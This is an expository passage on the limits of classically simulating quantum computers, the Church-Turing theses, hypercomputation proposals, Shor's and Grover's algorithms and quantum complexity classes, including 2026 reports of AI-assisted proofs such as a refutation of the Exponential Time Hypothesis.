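The lecture notes *Who can compete with quantum computers?* (2026) put the limit for a laptop at 20 to 30 qubits. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest simulation of this kind, which used 16,384 processors of the German supercomputer JUPITER. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 50 qubits would have needed eight times the usable memory, so the team stored each amplitude in 2 bytes, which loses some precision for most circuits. A simulation of n qubits stores 2ⁿ amplitudes, and each gate can change all of them, so every added qubit doubles both the memory and the time needed.

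These figures are for a method that works on any circuit. Some circuits are much easier to simulate. If the qubits are not entangled, each has its own two amplitudes, and the simulator stores only 2n numbers. *Matrix product states* also reduce storage for a row of qubits with limited entanglement. The simulator stores two small matrices for each qubit, one for 0 and one for 1, and multiplies n of them together, one per qubit, to compute an amplitude. If the matrices are χ × χ, this takes about 2nχ² numbers. For 50 qubits and χ = 100, that is a million numbers instead of 10¹⁵. But χ has to grow with the entanglement, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with n.

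Noise can make a quantum system easier to simulate by destroying entanglement. *Classical simulation of noisy quantum circuits via locally entanglement-optimal unravelings* (Cichy, Faehrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that typical circuits from some families that are otherwise hard to simulate can be simulated efficiently under a common type of noise, though other types can make simulation harder. This evidence comes from random circuits rather than living tissue, but it suggests that the number of particles in a warm brain is a poor guide to how hard the brain would be to simulate.

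### Adding up paths

A second method needs little memory. It uses the physicist Richard Feynman's version of quantum mechanics, in which the amplitude of a result is the sum of the amplitudes of all the paths that lead to it. The amplitude of a path is the product of the amplitudes of its steps.

Take one qubit that starts at 0 and goes through two Hadamard gates. It can reach 1 by two paths:

- 0 → 0 → 1, with amplitude (1/√2)(1/√2) = ½
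- 0 → 1 → 1, with amplitude (1/√2)(−1/√2) = −½

The amplitudes of the paths to 1 cancel, so the qubit never ends at 1. The two paths to 0 each have an amplitude of ½, for a total of 1, so it always ends at 0. A program that does this sum needs to store only the current path and the running total.

Dawson, Haselgrove and colleagues (2004), in *Quantum computing and polynomial equations over the finite field Z2*, turned the method into a counting problem. They built circuits from Hadamard gates and Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1. These two types of gate are enough for any quantum computation. Only the Hadamards make paths branch, so a circuit with h of them has 2ʰ paths, and each path has amplitude 1/√(2ʰ) with a plus or minus sign. If N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative paths to a result, its amplitude is

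(N₊ − N₋) / √(2ʰ)

The example circuit has three qubits and four Hadamard gates, which give 16 paths. Two of these paths lead from 000 back to 000, both with a positive sign, so the amplitude is 2/√16 = ½ and the probability is ¼.

With 100 Hadamards there are 2¹⁰⁰ paths, too many to follow one by one. Dawson and colleagues found that taking a random sample of the paths also fails. Even for an almost certain result, N₊ and N₋ may differ by only about 2⁵⁰, or one path in 10¹⁵. Detecting so small an imbalance would require a sample of about 10³⁰ paths, which is as many as there are in total. Sampling works well for ordinary probabilities because they are never negative and so cannot cancel.

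*Quantum Complexity Theory* (Bernstein and Vazirani, 1997) proved that BQP, the class of yes-or-no problems that quantum computers solve efficiently, is contained in *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no problems that a classical computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially, however long it takes. The sum over paths shows why. An efficient quantum computation has a polynomial number of steps, so a classical computer can write down any one path in a polynomial amount of memory. For each final state that means "yes", it follows the paths one at a time, reusing the same memory, and adds up their amplitudes. It then squares the size of that sum and adds the result to a running total, which gives the probability of "yes" once every such state has been counted. The computer answers "yes" if this probability is above one half.

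A quantum computer can run any classical program, so BQP also contains *P*, the class of problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently without randomness. This places BQP between P and PSPACE. Any proof that quantum computers are more efficient than classical ones would also prove that P and PSPACE are different, which Dawson and colleagues say would be a major breakthrough. The usual claim that quantum computers are faster for some problems therefore rests on strong evidence rather than a general proof.

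### Feynman's question and Deutsch's answer

The idea of a quantum computer grew out of the difficulty of simulating quantum systems. Feynman (1982), in *Simulating Physics with Computers*, wanted a computer whose size grew only in proportion to the region of space and time it simulated. Quantum mechanics seemed to rule this out for ordinary computers. If each of R particles can be in any of N places, there are Nᴿ arrangements, each with its own amplitude, so doubling the number of particles squares the number of arrangements. Feynman suggested building the computer from quantum parts instead, so that its size would grow in proportion to the system's. Lloyd (1996) took up this conjecture and presented simulating quantum systems as a task that quantum computers could do more efficiently than ordinary ones.

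Feynman also asked whether a local classical computer, one in which each part responds only to its neighbours, could use a source of random numbers to imitate quantum systems without storing all the amplitudes. He answered "certainly, No!", but because the question was restricted to local computers, his answer is not a claim about what classical computers can compute in general.

His example was a pair of photons that fly apart to two detectors. Each detector is set to some angle and gives one of two results. When both detectors are at the same angle, the results always match. If the photons cannot influence each other after they separate, they must both carry the same list of answers, one for each angle. Quantum mechanics requires the answers for angles 90° apart to be opposite. The answer must therefore change at least once between 0° and 90°, so if we divide that range into three steps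 of 30°, neighbouring angles can agree in at most two steps out of three. Detectors set 30° apart should then give matching results at most 67% of the time on average. Quantum mechanics predicts cos² 30°, or 75%, and experiments agree.

No local classical machine can reproduce this, but an ordinary program can, because it stores the amplitudes for both photons together and calculates both results from them. Feynman's argument limits how a classical computer can be laid out, and his point about the number of arrangements limits how small it can be, but neither limits what it can eventually calculate.

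In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) described a single quantum machine that can simulate any other quantum computer as accurately as desired. He found that it can do several things no Turing machine can, such as produce truly random numbers. But when the task is to calculate a definite whole number from another whole number, it can compute exactly what a Turing machine can.

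Deutsch also argued that the limits of computation depend on physics. Pocket calculators can add because the laws of nature allow objects whose behavior matches addition. Under other laws, addition might be impossible to carry out, or a machine might be able to solve the halting problem.

### Two theses about what machines can do

Quantum computing affects the two versions of the Church-Turing thesis differently. The physical version is that Turing machines can compute anything a physical device can. Both simulation methods above support it, since each gives the right probabilities after a finite number of steps.

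The efficiency version is also called the *extended* Church-Turing thesis, and Bernstein and Vazirani's formulation lets the Turing machine make random choices. Quantum computers cast doubt on this thesis because both simulation methods can take exponential time, and nobody has found a general method that does not.

Bernstein and Vazirani gave the first formal evidence against the extended thesis. In their basic problem, a subroutine contains a hidden string of n bits. Given another string, it returns one bit showing whether the two strings both have a 1 in an odd or even number of positions. A classical program therefore needs at least n calls to find the hidden string. A quantum program can call the subroutine on a superposition of all 2ⁿ strings, and the amplitudes for wrong answers then cancel, so it needs only two calls for a string of any length. By nesting the problem inside itself,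 Bernstein and Vazirani made a version that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time, while the number of steps a classical computer needs grows faster than any fixed power of n.

This proof assumes that the classical program can only call the subroutine and cannot find a shortcut by reading its code. Peter Shor later provided stronger evidence with an efficient quantum method for factoring whole numbers, a problem that involves no hidden subroutine.

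### Randomness

Four features of quantum mechanics might seem to let a quantum machine compute something that no Turing machine can. One is randomness. A Turing machine follows fixed rules, so it cannot produce a truly random sequence. An endless series of quantum coin tosses would almost certainly give a sequence that no program can print, because there are far more possible sequences than programs. In this narrow sense, a quantum device does something non-computable.

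But nobody chooses which sequence appears, so the sequence can't be used to answer a particular question. Like noise in neurons, randomness does not make a non-computable problem computable. Deutsch points out that a classical computer with a source of random numbers could only approximate some quantum probabilities, but it can do so to any desired accuracy, and no finite experiment could detect a small enough difference.

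### Amplitudes with endless digits

Amplitudes can take any value in a continuous range, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits for each one. In a chaotic classical system, rounding errors grow exponentially. If they grew that fast in a quantum simulation, no fixed precision would be enough for long.

Bernstein and Vazirani proved that they do not. A gate changes the list of amplitudes in the way that a rotation turns an arrow, without changing its length. If the list is slightly wrong, the next gate rotates the error but cannot enlarge it. It can only add a new error of its own. If each of T gates adds an error of at most ε, then

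total error ≤ Tε

Here the error is the length of the difference between the correct list and the simulated one. For a million gates, each accurate to one part in a billion, this error is at most 0.001, and the total error across the probabilities of all the results is at most 0.004. An accuracy of one part in a billion takes about 30 binary digits. Doubling the number of gates, T, requires only one more digit, so the digits needed grow with the logarithm of T.

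The same result limits what a quantum machine could gain from amplitudes with infinitely many digits. Digits that don't noticeably affect the simulation don't noticeably affect the machine either. If the binary digits of a gate's amplitude listed the answers to the halting problem, a computation would need on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps to reveal the hundredth answer, and the gate would have to stay accurate to about one part in 10³⁰ throughout.

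That would be hopeless in practice, but it would violate the Church-Turing thesis in principle. Deutsch takes the possibility seriously, citing the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on how compactly the digits of a single constant could encode such answers. The standard model of a quantum computer excludes this possibility by requiring that a program can calculate each gate's amplitudes to any desired accuracy. Whether nature's constants meet that requirement is a question about physics, but there is no evidence that they encode the answers to uncomputable problems, or that neurons could extract them.

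### Infinite materials

Physicists have found a question about quantum matter that no program can answer in general. A material's *spectral gap* is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest, which affects, for example, how the material behaves near absolute zero. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, considered a square grid of identical particles that interact only with their neighbours. As the grid grows without limit, the gap may stay above some fixed size, or the possible energies may form a continuous range starting at the lowest. They proved that no program can always determine from the rules of interaction which will happen.

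Their proof builds a Turing machine into the material. For each whole number n they constructed a set of interactions so that the infinite grid has a gap if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and has none if it runs forever. A program that could always detect the gap would therefore solve the halting problem. The construction works as follows:

1. The interactions favour a state that contains every stage of the machine's computation in superposition, like all the frames of a film at once.
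2. They also arrange the particles in a pattern of tiles that never repeats. The pattern contains squares of ever larger sizes, and the computation appears along one edge of each. A larger square gives the machine more tape and more time.
3. Reaching the halting state costs extra energy. If the machine halts, every square that is large enough pays this cost, and the total grows without limit as the grid does. That leaves a separate, simple state alone at the bottom, with a gap of at least 1 above it in the model's units.
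4. If the machine never halts, no square pays the cost, and the lowest energies form a continuous range.

This result is about infinite grids. For any finite grid, a program can in principle calculate all the energies and subtract the lowest from the next, but it cannot in general predict whether a gap will appear in some larger grid. Cubitt and colleagues point out that a material could seem to have no gap up to an enormous size and then suddenly acquire one, and that no program can calculate that size for every case.

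Someone who built larger and larger grids might therefore see a gap appear and learn that the machine halts, but they would learn the same thing by running the machine on a laptop. If the machine runs forever, neither method would ever show that. An ordinary computer with enough memory could do everything the material does, and a brain, like any grid that someone could build, is finite.

Cubitt and colleagues also describe their models as highly artificial. Each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and they did not know whether the effect would survive small changes to the interactions. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the result from grids to chains of particles. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) reports that the behaviour is unstable in such chains.

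### Proposals for hypercomputation

*Hypercomputation* means computing something that no Turing machine can. In 2001 the physicist Tien Kieu proposed a quantum method for a famous uncomputable problem, which is to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For the equation x² − 2y² = 7, the method uses a quantum system with two parts that hold x and y units of energy, and interactions that give each combination a total energy of

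(x² − 2y² − 7)²

This is zero exactly when x and y solve the equation, as x = 3 and y = 1 do. The experimenter starts with a simpler system in its lowest-energy state and slowly changes the interactions into these. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in its lowest-energy state, and a measurement shows whether its energy is zero.

How slowly the process must run depends on how small the energy gap above the lowest state becomes along the way. If a program could calculate a long enough running time for every equation, an ordinary computer could simulate the process for that long and solve the problem, which is impossible. So the experimenter has no general way to know when to trust a negative answer. Kieu suggested that the system had run long enough once a single result had a probability above one half, but in 2006 the mathematician Warren Smith published counterexamples.

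Energy is another obstacle. An equation's smallest solution may be a number like 10¹⁰⁰, and that many microwave photons would carry more energy than all the matter in the observable universe. With limited energy, the device can reach only a limited range of numbers, and an ordinary program can check all of them.

Other proposals rely on endless acceleration. A machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second and a quarter for its third would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could check every whole number, like Maudlin's imaginary mathematician. But quantum mechanics also limits speed. A system with average energy E above its lowest level needs at least

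t = πħ / (2E)

to change into a fully distinguishable state. Each halving of the time doubles the energy needed, and by the 350th step the machine would need more energy than all the matter in the observable universe contains.

None of this makes hypercomputation logically impossible. Deutsch imagines a physical theory that predicts that a certain device can determine which programs halt. Experimenters could test the device by running programs on an ordinary computer. If a program halted after the device had indicated that it never would, the theory would be wrong. They could trust the device's other answers only as far as they trusted the theory behind it, but Deutsch argues that people trust calculators on the same basis.

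### What the argument assumes

The argument that a quantum brain computes nothing that ordinary machines cannot assumes that standard quantum mechanics governs the brain, that the laws of quantum mechanics contain no uncomputable constants, and that a brain is a finite system with finite energy.

The last of these has support from the physics of black holes. Deutsch cites a limit on the number of distinguishable states inside a surface of area A, which is

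N = e^(Ac³/4ħG)

where c is the speed of light. For a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, large enough to hold a brain, the exponent is about 10⁶⁸. N is then far too large for anyone to store a list of that many amplitudes, but it is finite, so such a list would present no problem of computability.

Penrose rejects the first assumption, because he thinks an undiscovered, non-computable law governs collapse. Simulating quantum circuits cannot refute him, because those simulations use the equations he thinks are incomplete. Deutsch concluded that quantum theory is compatible with the simulation of every finite physical system, but that physicists cannot settle whether nature allows this until they understand its laws better. If the existing laws are correct, however, superposition and entanglement alone cannot make a mind non-computable.

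## Which problems quantum computing makes easy

A quantum computer needs far fewer steps than an ordinary computer for some problems, but not for most. At the top of his blog, above posts such as *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Scott Aaronson rejects the claim, common in popular accounts, that a quantum computer tries every possible answer at once and reads off the right one. If that claim were true, a quantum brain could quickly solve any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

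Suppose a file has a 20-bit password, so there are about a million possibilities. A quantum computer can put 20 qubits into an equal superposition of all possible passwords and run a checking program once, which pairs each password with the result "right" or "wrong". But measuring the qubits gives only one password, chosen at random, and its result. The chance that this password is right is about one in a million, the same as for a single random guess on an ordinary computer.

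### Interference

To do better, the computer has to change the odds before the measurement. It does this through *interference*, in which amplitudes for the same result reinforce or cancel each other.

A small example comes from a problem that Deutsch posed in 1985. A subroutine takes one bit and returns one bit, and the task is to find out whether it gives the same answer for 0 as for 1. An ordinary program has to call it twice. Let s₀ be +1 if the subroutine returns 0 for the input 0, and −1 if it returns 1. Let s₁ be the same for the input 1. A quantum program then needs only one call:

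1. A Hadamard gate puts a qubit into the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2.
2. The call multiplies the amplitude of |0⟩ by s₀ and the amplitude of |1⟩ by s₁.
3. A second Hadamard gate leaves |0⟩ with amplitude (s₀ + s₁)/2 and |1⟩ with amplitude (s₀ − s₁)/2.

If the two answers match, the amplitude of |1⟩ cancels and the measurement always gives 0. If they differ, the amplitude of |0⟩ cancels and the measurement always gives 1. The result shows whether the answers match, but not what either of them is.

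The hard part of designing a quantum algorithm is making wrong answers cancel without knowing in advance which ones are wrong. For most problems, nobody knows how to do this well enough to gain much.

### Shor's factoring algorithm

Factoring is the best-known problem with a suitable pattern. RSA, a widely used encryption system, works because ordinary computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot easily recover them from the product. In 1994 Peter Shor found an efficient quantum method for recovering them.

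The method starts with the number to be factored, N, and a smaller base that shares no factor with it. With N = 15 and base 7, the powers of 7 leave these remainders when divided by 15:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7ˣ | 1 | 7 | 49 | 343 | 2,401 | 16,807 |
| Remainder | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 7 |

The remainders repeat with period 4. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 15 must divide

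7⁴ − 1 = (7² − 1)(7² + 1) = 48 × 50

But 15 divides neither 48 nor 50, so each must share a prime factor with 15. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5, which gives the two factors of 15. An ordinary computer can find greatest common divisors quickly using Euclid's algorithm.

Some bases don't work. The powers of 14 have period 2, which leads to 13 × 15, but the greatest common factors of these numbers with N are 1 and 15, which don't help factor it. Of the eight bases below 15 that share no factor with N except 1, six work. For any odd N with at least two different prime factors, at least half of such bases work, so a few random choices are usually enough.

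Only finding the period requires a quantum computer. For this example, four qubits can hold the exponents from 0 to 15:

1. The computer puts the exponents into an equal superposition and calculates the remainder of 7ˣ for all of them, in a second set of qubits.
2. It measures the remainder. If the result is 4, say, only the exponents 2, 6, 10 and 14 are left, each with amplitude ½. They are 4 apart, but measuring them now would give just one of them, which says nothing about the spacing.
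3. It instead applies a *quantum Fourier transform*. This gives each possible result y an amplitude that is the sum of four terms, one for each remaining exponent.

Each term is like an arrow of length ⅛ that points in a direction set by x and y. From one exponent to the next, the arrow turns by y/4 of a full circle:

| Result y | Turn between arrows | Total length | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
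| 0, 4, 8, 12 | None, or whole turns | ½ | ¼ each |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | A quarter turn, plus any whole turns | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 6, 10, 14 | A half turn, plus any whole turns | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | Three quarters, plus any whole turns | 0 | 0 |

If the remainder had been 13 instead of 4, the exponents would have been 3, 7, 11 and 15. For each result, all four arrows would have turned by the same extra angle, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

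The measurement therefore gives 0, 4, 8 or 12. Dividing 4 and 12 by 16 gives ¼ and ¾, and the denominator of both fractions is the period, 4. A result of 8 gives ½, which suggests a period of 2, but this is wrong because 7² leaves a remainder of 4. A result of 0 gives no information. After a result of 0 or 8, the computer runs the procedure again. For larger numbers, the period rarely divides the number of exponents exactly, so the computer uses more qubits and an ordinary calculation finds the nearest suitable fraction.

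For a 2,048-bit number, a common size for RSA, the first step requires about 4,000 multiplications. These take roughly 10¹⁰ gates with schoolbook multiplication, and the Fourier transform adds only about ten million. The total gate count without error correction grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits.

An ordinary computer could look for the period by listing remainders, but the period can be nearly as large as N itself. The best known classical method for large numbers, the *number field sieve*, looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder. Shor's algorithm finds such a pair too: in the example, 49² and 1² both leave a remainder of 1. The sieve has to build its squares from numbers that are products of small primes. It tests huge quantities of candidates to find enough of them, and they become rarer as N grows. The number of steps is roughly

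e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This grows more slowly than an exponential in the number of bits but faster than any polynomial. For 2,048 bits it gives about 10³⁵ steps.

Nobody has proved that ordinary computers need so many steps. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number, the second classical factoring record in 16 days. By the formula, a 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits and above are still secure.

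In late November, rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time classical method for factoring. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of 25 November. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies six AI-generated papers from Google Research as a likely source. These papers prove the running time of the number field sieve without relying on unproven assumptions, but they don't make the sieve faster. If someone does find an efficient classical method, factoring will no longer be an example of a quantum advantage, but other examples will remain.

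Mathematicians also continue to find new quantum algorithms. Cryptographers had begun to replace RSA with systems based on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, because they knew of no efficient way to break them, even with a quantum computer. On 30 November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Now It Can Be Told* that Anthropic was about to publish a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI, for some of the main lattice problems. It runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning that the exponent of n grows as a power of log n. Its constant factors are so large that it would be impractical even on a full-scale quantum computer.

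### Grover's search

The password problem has no repeating pattern to exploit. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover nevertheless found a way to speed it up.

With four candidates, each starts with amplitude ½. One query to the checking program flips the sign of the right candidate's amplitude, so the amplitudes become ½, ½, ½ and −½, with an average of ¼. The computer then reflects every amplitude about the average, replacing a with ½ − a. The three wrong candidates drop to 0 and the right one rises to 1, so measuring always gives the right candidate after a single query.

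Larger searches need more rounds, which are easiest to picture geometrically. Draw the state as an arrow of length 1. The vertical axis represents the right candidate, and the horizontal axis represents an equal superposition of all the others. The arrow's height is the amplitude of the right candidate, so the square of the height is the chance of finding it. With N candidates, the arrow starts at a small angle θ above the horizontal, where

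sin θ = 1/√N

For a million candidates, θ is about 0.001 radians, or a seventeenth of a degree. Each round has two steps:

1. The query flips the arrow over the horizontal axis, from θ to −θ.
2. The computer reflects the arrow about its starting direction, which takes it from −θ to 3θ. This step doesn't require knowing the answer, because the starting state is the same whichever candidate is right.

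Two reflections make a rotation, so every round turns the arrow by 2θ. After k rounds it is at an angle of (2k + 1)θ. It is almost vertical when

k ≈ (π/4)√N ≈ 785

An ordinary computer that checks the candidates one by one needs about 500,000 queries on average.

The geometry also shows why "trying everything at once" is a poor description. After about 1,570 rounds, the arrow has turned past the vertical and is nearly horizontal again. The chance of finding the right candidate is then lower than at the start, even though the computer has made twice as many queries as it needed to bring the arrow close to vertical.

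Grover's search applies to any problem where a program can check a candidate solution, but the gain is limited. A puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰⁰ candidate solutions. Grover's search needs about 9 × 10¹⁴ queries to solve it, and every two extra choices double that number.

### Why no quantum search can do much better

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in a 1997 paper that no quantum algorithm can improve much on this if it can only query candidates. Their proof compares a search with no right candidate to a search with exactly one.

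1. Run any algorithm that makes T queries when no candidate is right. At each query, the squared amplitudes of all the candidates add up to at most 1, so over the whole run they add up to at most T. With N candidates to share this total, at least one of them gets no more than T/N.
2. Now make that candidate the right one. Each query flips the sign of its amplitude α, which moves the state by a distance of 2|α|. The gates that follow cannot enlarge the difference, just as they cannot enlarge rounding errors.
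3. If T squared amplitudes add up to at most T/N, the amplitudes themselves add up to at most T/√N. The final states of the two runs are therefore at most 2T/√N apart.

With a million candidates and ten queries, the distance is at most 0.02, too small for a measurement to detect reliably. To tell the two cases apart with certainty, the distance must be √2, so the algorithm needs at least √(N/2), or about 707 queries. Grover's algorithm uses 785, which is close to this minimum.

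The proof assumes that the algorithm can run the checking program but not examine it. An algorithm that uses the puzzle's structure might find a shortcut, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular puzzle is hard.

### Why large speed-ups need structure

Shor's algorithm depends on a repeating pattern, while Grover's works without one but gives a much smaller speedup. In 2009 Aaronson and the computer scientist Andris Ambainis made a conjecture that would make part of this contrast precise. Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question about an enormous string of random bits, which it can look up only one at a time or, on a quantum computer, in superposition. Their conjecture implied that if a quantum computer can answer the question with T queries, an ordinary computer can answer it for most such strings with a number of queries that is at most some fixed power of T.

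In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof obtained with an internal Claude model. Earlier work had shown that the chance that a quantum program answers "yes" after T queries is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The new theorem is that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence on its value. An ordinary computer can look up that bit, put its value into the polynomial, then repeat with the next influential bit. When no influential bits are left, the polynomial hardly varies, so the computer can estimate how likely the quantum program is to answer "yes".

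Aaronson points out that this rules out only a kind of quantum speed-up that he and Ambainis had already expected not to exist, although some commentators took it to mean the end of quantum speed-ups altogether. It has no effect on Shor's algorithm, where the remainders are periodic rather than random. It also applies only to yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem about random bits in which a quantum computer has an exponential advantage.

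### Simulating molecules and materials

Feynman's idea was to use quantum computers to simulate matter. This is their most natural use, because the computer and the matter follow the same equations. Lloyd worked out a general method for these simulations.

Consider a row of 50 spins, each of which interacts with its neighbours. That makes 49 interactions. The simulation uses one qubit for each spin. In nature all the interactions act at the same time, whereas a quantum computer applies gates in sequence. The method therefore divides the time t into m short steps and applies 49 gates in each, one for every interaction. Applying them in sequence causes an error, but the error shrinks as the steps get shorter. If the strength of each interaction is at most 1, in units where ħ is 1, the error is at most

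48t² / m

To simulate t = 10 with an error of 0.01, the quantum computer needs 480,000 steps, or about 24 million gates. Doubling the number of spins to 100 roughly quadruples the gate count, to about 97 million. For a classical computer that stores every amplitude, the same doubling squares the number of amplitudes. The quantum advantage is greatest when entanglement spreads widely, because classical shortcuts such as matrix product states then stop helping.

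Chemists often want to know a molecule's energy, which helps determine how fast it reacts or how tightly it binds to another molecule. In a state with a definite energy E, the amplitudes rotate at a steady rate of E/ħ. The Fourier transform that finds the period in Shor's algorithm can also measure this rate.

Some questions about matter may be too hard even for quantum computers. To measure the lowest energy of a molecule, the computer has to start from a state that resembles the lowest-energy state. If the two states overlap with an amplitude of 0.1, only about one run in a hundred gives the right energy. For many molecules, chemists can prepare a good enough approximation. But in 1999 the physicist Alexei Kitaev proved that finding the lowest energy of an arbitrary system of interacting particles is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and most researchers don't expect quantum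 computers to solve that problem efficiently.

Running a quantum program is a physical process, so a classical computer that could efficiently simulate all quantum systems could also run Shor's factoring algorithm efficiently. If the brain used large entangled states, the quantum speed-up for simulation would be far more relevant to it than the speed-up for factoring.

### Where BQP lies

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that an ordinary computer can check efficiently. An example is *3-SAT*, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula such as

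(x or y or not z) and (not x or y or z) and …

Finding such an assignment may be hard, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning that every problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently, so an efficient method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Factoring, phrased as the question of whether N has a factor below some limit, is in both NP and BQP, but most researchers doubt that it is NP-complete.

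Ordinary efficient computation, P, lies inside both NP and BQP, which both lie inside PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any two of these four classes are different. Some of the evidence that they differ comes from *oracles*, black-box subroutines that both classical and quantum computers may call. Researchers can count the queries to an oracle and use the counts to prove results that nobody can currently prove for ordinary programs.

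| Statement | Proved outright? | Proved for some oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| P lies inside BQP, which lies inside PSPACE | Yes | Yes, for every oracle |
| BQP contains factoring | Yes | |
| BQP contains problems outside P | No | Yes, by Bernstein and Vazirani |
| NP contains problems outside BQP | No | Yes, by Bennett and colleagues |
| BQP contains problems outside NP | No | Yes, including by Raz and Tal |

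The fourth line comes from the search theorem, which shows that a quantum computer needs about 2^(n/2) queries to determine whether a black box accepts any of 2ⁿ candidates. This is an NP question because one query is enough to check a candidate.

In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved a much stronger version of the last line. Their oracle contains two long lists of plus and minus signs. Either both lists are random, or the second is correlated with the Fourier transform of the first. A quantum computer can tell which is true with few queries, because it can apply a Fourier transform to a superposition of the whole list. Raz and Tal showed this problem lies outside the *polynomial hierarchy*, an extension of NP. An NP question asks whether a solution exists. The hierarchy also includes questions such as whether a player has a move that wins against every possible reply, with any fixed number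 of alternating moves. So for this oracle, even a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly could not efficiently match a quantum computer.

Oracle results can be misleading, however. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a recent example. *IP* is the class of problems for which a powerful but untrustworthy adviser can convince an ordinary computer of the right answer by responding to its questions. Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle that puts BQP outside IP. Without an oracle, BQP is inside IP, because IP equals PSPACE, which contains BQP. An oracle separation therefore shows what a computer can't do by querying a black box alone, but the same separation can be false for real programs.

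Most researchers expect that P and NP differ and that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve NP-complete problems. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a related statement, the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The *permanent* is the result of choosing one number from each row and column in every possible way, multiplying the numbers in each choice, and adding up the products. The *determinant* is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products, and calculating it takes relatively few additions and multiplications. The new proofs show that the number of operations needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

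Computer scientists have regarded this result as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, but it doesn't imply that P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. It had fallen from 97% to 95% a month earlier, when a classical algorithm for 3-SAT overturned a widely held assumption.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

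In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would be true even if 3-SAT needed only slightly more than polynomial time.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Within a day, Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies verified their results in Lean, and others soon found simpler proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one that appeared about a month later.

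The notation 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means that for every constant c > 0, however small, the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's version takes roughly

2^(Cn × log log n / √(log n))

steps for some constant C, as Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, but extremely slowly.

| Method for 3-SAT | Approximate number of steps |
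|---|---|
| Checking every assignment | 2ⁿ |
| Plain Grover search | 2^(0.5n) |
| Best classical method before October 2026 | 2^(0.386n) |
| The same method combined with Grover's | 2^(0.193n) |
| New classical algorithms | 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ |

Classical methods for 3-SAT became faster than plain Grover search years earlier. The new algorithms are also faster than every quantum method that takes 2^(cn) steps, including those that combine Grover's search with a better classical method. This doesn't contradict the search theorem, because the algorithms use the formula itself instead of only testing assignments.

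They make no difference in practice. If C were 1, OpenAI's running-time bound would fall below Grover's 2^(0.5n) only when n exceeded 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables. The real threshold is far higher. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's fastest version checks every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

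The theoretical consequences are larger. Researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding a group of k people in a crowd of n who all know each other. Those arguments no longer establish their conclusions, although, as Fortnow notes, the conclusions may still be true. Any version of the hypothesis for quantum computers also fails, because a quantum computer can run the classical algorithm.

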